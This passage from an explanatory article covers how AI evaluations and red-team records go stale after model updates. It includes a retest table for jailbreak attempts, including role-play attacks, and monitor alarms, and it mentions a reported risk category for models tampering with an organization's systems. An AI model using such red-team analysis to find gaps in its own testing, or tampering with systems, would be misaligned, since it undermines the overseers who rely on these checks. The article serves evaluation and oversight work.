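| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift passes a threshold | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error. The triggered policy achieved about 62% of the accuracy gain from yearly retraining at 27% of the cost. Whether the rest of the gain is worth 33 more units of cost depends on how much a wrongly approved loan costs.

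The result looks better than it is because Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same years on which they scored the policy. A lender in 2010 could not have done that. The volatility intervals for the two policies also overlap almost completely (0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066). The policy's one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7 units, so the total of 12 makes sense only if it includes the initial training, which was not counted for the "never update" policy.

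The triggered policy also measured drift and accuracy every year, so it saved money only on retraining. The study therefore supports using cheap, regular checks to decide when to do expensive work. It is not evidence that a developer can do without scheduled tests.

### What survives a model update

An update rarely makes a whole evaluation obsolete. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a way to find the parts that need redoing. The paper is about projectibility, which is whether results from observed cases justify a particular claim about unobserved ones. It describes each piece of evidence by the system tested, the rule for choosing cases, the operating conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. An evaluator compares the old test with the new claim on these five points, and each mismatch needs its own evidence.

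When a model has changed materially, evaluators need new evidence for claims about its outputs, even if the product name is the same. They can often reuse the task definitions, the rules for choosing cases, the reference answers and the scoring procedure.

Reynolds illustrates this with invented results for a law firm that tests an AI research assistant. Lawyers review every memo, and the firm will accept defects in up to 3% of reviewed memos. On one type of question, 1 of 200 memos is still defective after review. The upper bound on the true rate is 2.35%, so the evidence supports using the assistant for those questions. When the testers add irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of 200 memos are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, so it is unresolved whether the assistant meets the 3% limit. Any claim about a later version of the model is also unresolved, because the firm has no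 data showing whether it is better or worse. The firm can freeze the current version, or make its approval depend on a retest after each update.

Evidence about parts that did not change can still lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the lawyers catch 95% of invented citations but only 20% of missing ones. Per 100 drafts, the old model invents 18 citations and omits 2, and 2.5 of these errors survive review. The new model invents 2 and omits 8. It makes half as many errors, but 6.5 survive. A firm that reused the lawyers' overall catch rate with the old model, 87.5%, would have predicted 1.25 surviving errors. The lawyers work as before, but their success depends on the kind of error the model makes. Reynolds gives a similar example to show that two sound studies don't automatically combine into a sound conclusion.

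An evaluator also needs item-by-item results to tell what an update changed. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared scores with and without it. In the median comparison, gains on some questions largely offset losses on others, so the average score moved by less than one percentage point even though scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.

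### Retests for the five-month red-team record

The table shows which parts of its record the red team in the first section could keep after various events, assuming it stored full transcripts and logged the conditions of each attempt.

| Event | What the team can keep | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tightens its usage policy | All transcripts | New verdicts on the transcripts, but no new attempts |
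| The developer replaces the AI judge that scores answers | All transcripts | Old and new transcripts scored by the same judge |
| Attackers shift toward role-play | Success rates for each type of attack | The new mix, and a small check of the role-play rate |
| Attackers invent a new method | Success rates for the old methods | Attempts with the new method |
| The developer changes the system prompt, filter or reasoning effort | Attack list and scoring rules | A sample of every type of attack under the new settings |
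| The developer releases a new model | Attack list and scoring rules | A full retest, plus a search for new attacks |
| A monitor raises an alarm, with no announcement | Everything, provisionally | A short test, then a full one if the results differ |
| A serious incident occurs | Results for unrelated behavior | An investigation, and new tests based on the incident |
| Nothing happens for nine weeks | Everything | A routine repeat |

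To check whether the rise in its monthly counts is real, the team could make another 500 attempts under the same conditions. This would give it about a 75% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%.

Until a full retest of a new release is complete, the previous-rate baseline is a reasonable forecast for ordinary use, but it does not cover attacks that only the new model makes possible.

### Refreshing a benchmark without losing the comparison

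A benchmark that keeps the same tasks goes out of date, but replacing the tasks means a new model's scores can't be compared directly with its predecessors'. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that security benchmarks work like a consumer price index, which tracks the price of a basket of goods and updates the basket as people's purchases change. Their practical version keeps a fixed core of tasks for long-term comparison and adds a live set drawn from newly disclosed flaws and current hacking competitions.

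Price statisticians handle a change of basket by pricing the old and new baskets in the same period, and evaluators can do something similar by running the old model on the new tasks:

| | Fixed core | 2026 live tasks | 2027 live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| New model | 60% | – | 35% |

In this invented example, the published scores, each on the live tasks of the model's own year, rise by only 5 points, from 30% to 35%. But the old model solves 20% of the 2027 tasks, so these are harder and the real gain is 15 points. The gain on the core is 20 points. The extra 5 points could arise because the new model has seen some of the core tasks, or because it has improved more on older kinds of problem. With 50 tasks in each set, sampling noise of about 7 points per score would hide such a difference, so the sets need to be much larger. The comparison also requires access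 to the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

Training can still give a model an advantage on fresh tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that models can learn a benchmark's format, such as the usual structure of a hacking challenge, and so score higher on tasks they have never seen. An AI model could write new tasks cheaply, but if it shares blind spots with the model under test, its tasks won't reveal them.

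### What developers and the EU require

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Seven scored 10% or less on how often the company commits to evaluating its models. The Korean company Naver promised an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised one at least every six months. Only Anthropic scored 100%, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power.

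That score appears to describe a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If Anthropic concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy combines a schedule with triggers, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Its main provisions set a deadline for the reports, not for repeating any particular test, so a new report could rely on an old result.

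Strict deadlines also have drawbacks. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The version published in July 2025 requires companies that sign it to run lighter evaluations between full risk assessments, at trigger points that each company chooses. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including for models that have not changed. The code does not set an interval for repeating a given test. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without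 defining the term.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows why earlier verdicts need review. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised one risk level, which covers hazards such as models tampering with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company also downgraded one of its February verdicts and disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. A log can expose this kind of failed assumption if somebody checks whether the filters are on.

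Outside reviews also describe models as of a particular date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15, so a reader who wants to know about the models Anthropic was using in November needs newer evidence.

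### What to assume before the results arrive

Someone waiting for a retest still has to act. Trusting the old record is risky, but ignoring it discards whatever is still accurate. Poker researchers have developed a compromise for playing against an opponent whose habits are only partly known.

Suppose, for example, that the record shows a rock-paper-scissors opponent playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With $1 at stake per game, always playing paper would earn an average of $0.25 a game. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses $1 a game. Playing each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent.

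In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed an approach between these extremes, called a restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the record with probability w and otherwise makes whatever moves hurt the player most. The player then chooses the best strategy against that mixture:

| Trust in the record, w | Best strategy | Result if the record is right | Worst possible result |
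|---|---|---|---|
| Below 67% | Each move one third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| 67% to 89% | Rock one third, paper two thirds | +$0.17 | −$0.33 |
| Above 89% | Always paper | +$0.25 | −$1.00 |

Below 67%, the opponent's free moves can cancel out the habit of playing rock, leaving nothing to exploit. The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the maximum profit with one-third of the maximum risk. Johanson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Texas hold'em, where giving up a little profit against the recorded opponent made a program much harder for other opponents to beat.

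*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes a data-biased response, in which w depends on how often the record shows the opponent in each situation. A poker player may have seen an opponent's first bet thousands of times but a late raise only twice. The player can then exploit the opponent's habits in the first situation and play safe in the second. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose w = n/(n + 10), where n is the number of observed moves. The player plays safe for the first 20 observations, uses the mixture until 80, and always plays paper after that. If the opponent has been away and 100 old observations now count as only 50 new ones, the player goes back to the mixture.

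A red team can adapt the idea for planning by averaging the recorded success rate and a pessimistic one, with weights w and 1 − w. Suppose role-play attacks succeeded 6% of the time in 300 attempts, and the team's pessimistic rate is 30%. After a model update, the team counts the 300 old attempts as 30 new ones, so w is 75% and the planning rate is 12%. If 60 new attempts also succeed 6% of the time, w rises to 90% and the planning rate falls to 8.4%. For a type of attack the team has never tried, the planning rate stays at 30%.

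The 30% is a judgment. In poker, a program can calculate from the rules the worst an opponent can do. Nobody has a complete list of attacks on an AI model, and the worst case is that every attack succeeds. A developer who always assumed that would never release anything. The team could instead use the highest success rate that an adaptive attacker has achieved against a similar model, and should state that an unknown attack might succeed more often.

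Assuming the worst, where that is possible, costs money. Safe play in rock-paper-scissors gives up $250 over 1,000 games against an opponent who does favor rock. Suppose the company with the $200,000 loss needs two weeks to retest. Half the loss would come in that time, and switching off the risky feature for those weeks would cost $10,000. After the new model version, with p at 32%, leaving the feature on has an expected cost of about $32,000, so the company should switch it off. Before the new version, with p at 3%, the expected cost was about $3,000, so the company could have left the feature on during the retest.
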